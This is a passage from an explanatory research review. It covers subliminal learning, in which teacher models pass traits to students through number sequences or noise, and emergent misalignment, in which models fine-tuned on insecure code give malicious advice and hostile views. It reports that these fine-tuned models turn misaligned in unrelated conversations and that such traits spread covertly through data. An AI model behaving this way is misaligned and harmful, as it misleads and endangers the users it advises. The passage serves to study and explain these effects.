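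Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen, and its core takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher move a short distance $\delta$ while it acquires the trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about $\langle\phi(x),\delta\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the tangent feature vector at the shared starting weights. If the student takes a gradient step to match the teacher under squared loss, its weights change by

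$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\langle\phi(x),\delta\rangle\,\phi(x)$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

$$\langle\Delta\theta,\delta\rangle=\eta\,\langle\phi(x),\delta\rangle^2\ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

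The shared starting point is essential because a student with different initial weights has different tangent features, and the gap between its output and the teacher's mostly reflects how the two networks differed from the start. The overlap is then a product of two unrelated numbers, so it can have either sign.

Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the student can move more perpendicular to the teacher's direction than along it. For example, with $\phi(x)=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$, the student moves in proportion to $(0.36,0.48)$. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers the student's first step near the shared weights and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Over a long run, the student may match the teacher's visible outputs while accumulating changes unrelated to the trait.

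In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the condition on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs, which they call ghost outputs, and trained a teacher on the digits without training the ghost outputs directly. They then trained a student only to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, so the student saw no digits or labels during this training.

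| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the ghost output layer trained | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layers trained | 73.11% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so transfer vanished without a shared initialization. The last two rows are also relevant to the different senses of "unchanged". Matching ghost outputs sends no gradient to the layer that scores the digits, so the student can improve at digits only if its hidden activations change. The researchers therefore use a kernel to explain a mechanism that works entirely by changing hidden representations.

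To extend the argument beyond one training step, Li and colleagues assume that tangent features drift slowly and that interference between training examples averages out. They measured how far each step moved the student's digit scores in the right direction. The movement was noisy but consistently positive with shared initial weights, and stayed near zero with different ones. These results fit the account but do not measure how much the kernel changed.

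Their experiments with a language model do not test the initialization condition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the cat as its favorite animal 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% of the time after training on number sequences from a teacher model biased toward cats. With sequences from an unbiased teacher, the rate was 2.9%. Responses to random number prompts transferred the preference better than responses to medical questions (90.8% against 34.3%). The researchers predicted this order, reasoning that unstructured inputs overlap with more of the model's tangent features, but they did not measure the overlap in the language model.

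The theorem also fits many language model experiments only loosely. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but instructing a teacher to love cats leaves its weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests how the theorem might extend to such cases. Removing a single direction from the instructed teacher's activations eliminated nearly all of the training data's effect. Adding that direction to the activations of a model without the instruction produced data that transferred the trait. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations resembles a small change in that layer's weights, so an instructed teacher may behave approximately like one whose weights have changed.

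At least one other explanation also accounts for why the teacher and student need a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as a random network that turns a bias into arbitrary shifts in its output. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure could recover the bias from those shifts. This account also explains why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. The kernel explanation has good support in the digit experiments, where researchers can follow each step, but it remains largely untested, though plausible, for language models.

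### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a class. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

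A fixed kernel could in principle produce it. Suppose training raises the same kind of output by $r$ on a large number of examples, each of which has similarity $\rho$ to all the others. If a new prompt has similarity $s$ to every training example, kernel regression shifts its output by about

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{s}{\rho}\,r$$

With $r=4$ and $s=0.1$, the shift is 0.8 when the training examples are closely related ($\rho=0.5$). It rises to 4, as large as on the training data, when the examples are no more similar to each other than to the new prompt ($\rho=0.1$). Training on a dataset that looks narrow to a reader can therefore generalize widely if the features its examples share in the kernel also appear in ordinary conversation.

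The kernel account might even be consistent with the result of the classroom control. A model that has been asked for insecure code already assigns it high probability, so the output derivatives are small and training changes the model little.

If a kernel explanation is right, measurements made before training should reveal which prompts the fine-tuned model will answer badly, and there is good evidence that they partly do. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful responses, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of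 up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average, as expected if similarity to the test questions matters.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted individual prompts' alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance. Fine-tuning shifted the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so when those activations had overlapped beforehand. Both studies compare activations, so they show that generalization follows similarity in the original model, but not that it follows the eNTK.

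The evidence from gradients is less favorable. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 6,000 insecure code examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They measured how similar each example's loss gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. They then calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% would mean no connection.

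| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 43.1% | 86.5% |

If the kernel had stayed fixed, the link between insecure code and harmful answers should have been detectable before fine-tuning. It was weak in Qwen and slightly opposite to the expected direction in Mistral. Training therefore appears to have created the link, which favors feature change over a fixed kernel.

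The rise from 43.1% to 86.5% is weaker evidence that the tangent features changed than it appears, because a loss gradient combines tangent features with output derivatives. After fine-tuning, the model assigns a higher probability to insecure code than to secure code, so the two groups' gradients would change even if the tangent features had not. Mistral's score before training is harder to discount, since a fixed kernel depends only on the starting gradients. But the method is approximate, because it uses only the last four blocks of the network and compresses each gradient heavily. Its results can also be erratic. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored harmful answers written by Mistral, the figure fell to 24.7%.

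Gradients at the starting weights did help with a more ordinary problem, the gradual erosion of safety during fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues used a small, general-purpose Qwen model to find examples in a public fine-tuning dataset whose gradients resembled those of unsafe answers. Removing the fifth of the examples with the closest resemblance left three other models more resistant to attack than removing the fifth that a language model had judged least safe. A fixed kernel may therefore describe this gradual erosion better than it describes the jump from insecure code to general malice.

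*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient similarity by retraining. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on harmful career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples scored as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made little difference. Gradient overlap therefore identifies examples that drive the effect. But the gradients came from the model after fine-tuning, so the result does not show that the overlap existed beforehand. Training on only 5% of the data, or about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect. The formula above allows for this, because the number of examples drops out once it is large.

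A popular explanation of emergent misalignment appeals to personas, patterns of character that a model picks up from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on directions already present in the activations before any misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied features, meaning interpretable patterns in the activations. In misaligned models, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active and those for refusal and empathy were less active, though most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. Fine-tuning can amplify an existing pattern with or without changing the tangent features, so the persona explanation is compatible with both accounts.

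It also has critics. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from OLMo models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code, and found the two directions almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as response length, strongly affect how misalignment appears and disappears, and finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

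Current evidence suggests that similarity in the original model explains much of why emergent misalignment varies across prompts. Feature change better explains how insecure code becomes linked with harmful answers at all, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests mainly on one model. Many of these experiments also used LoRA, which may make training less linear than full fine-tuning because it produces larger weight changes and new singular directions.

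Two experiments would largely settle the question. Putting a misaligned model's final weights into the Taylor expansion would show whether the linearized model still gives harmful answers. Training the linearized model on insecure code from the start would show whether the original tangent features are enough to produce such answers.
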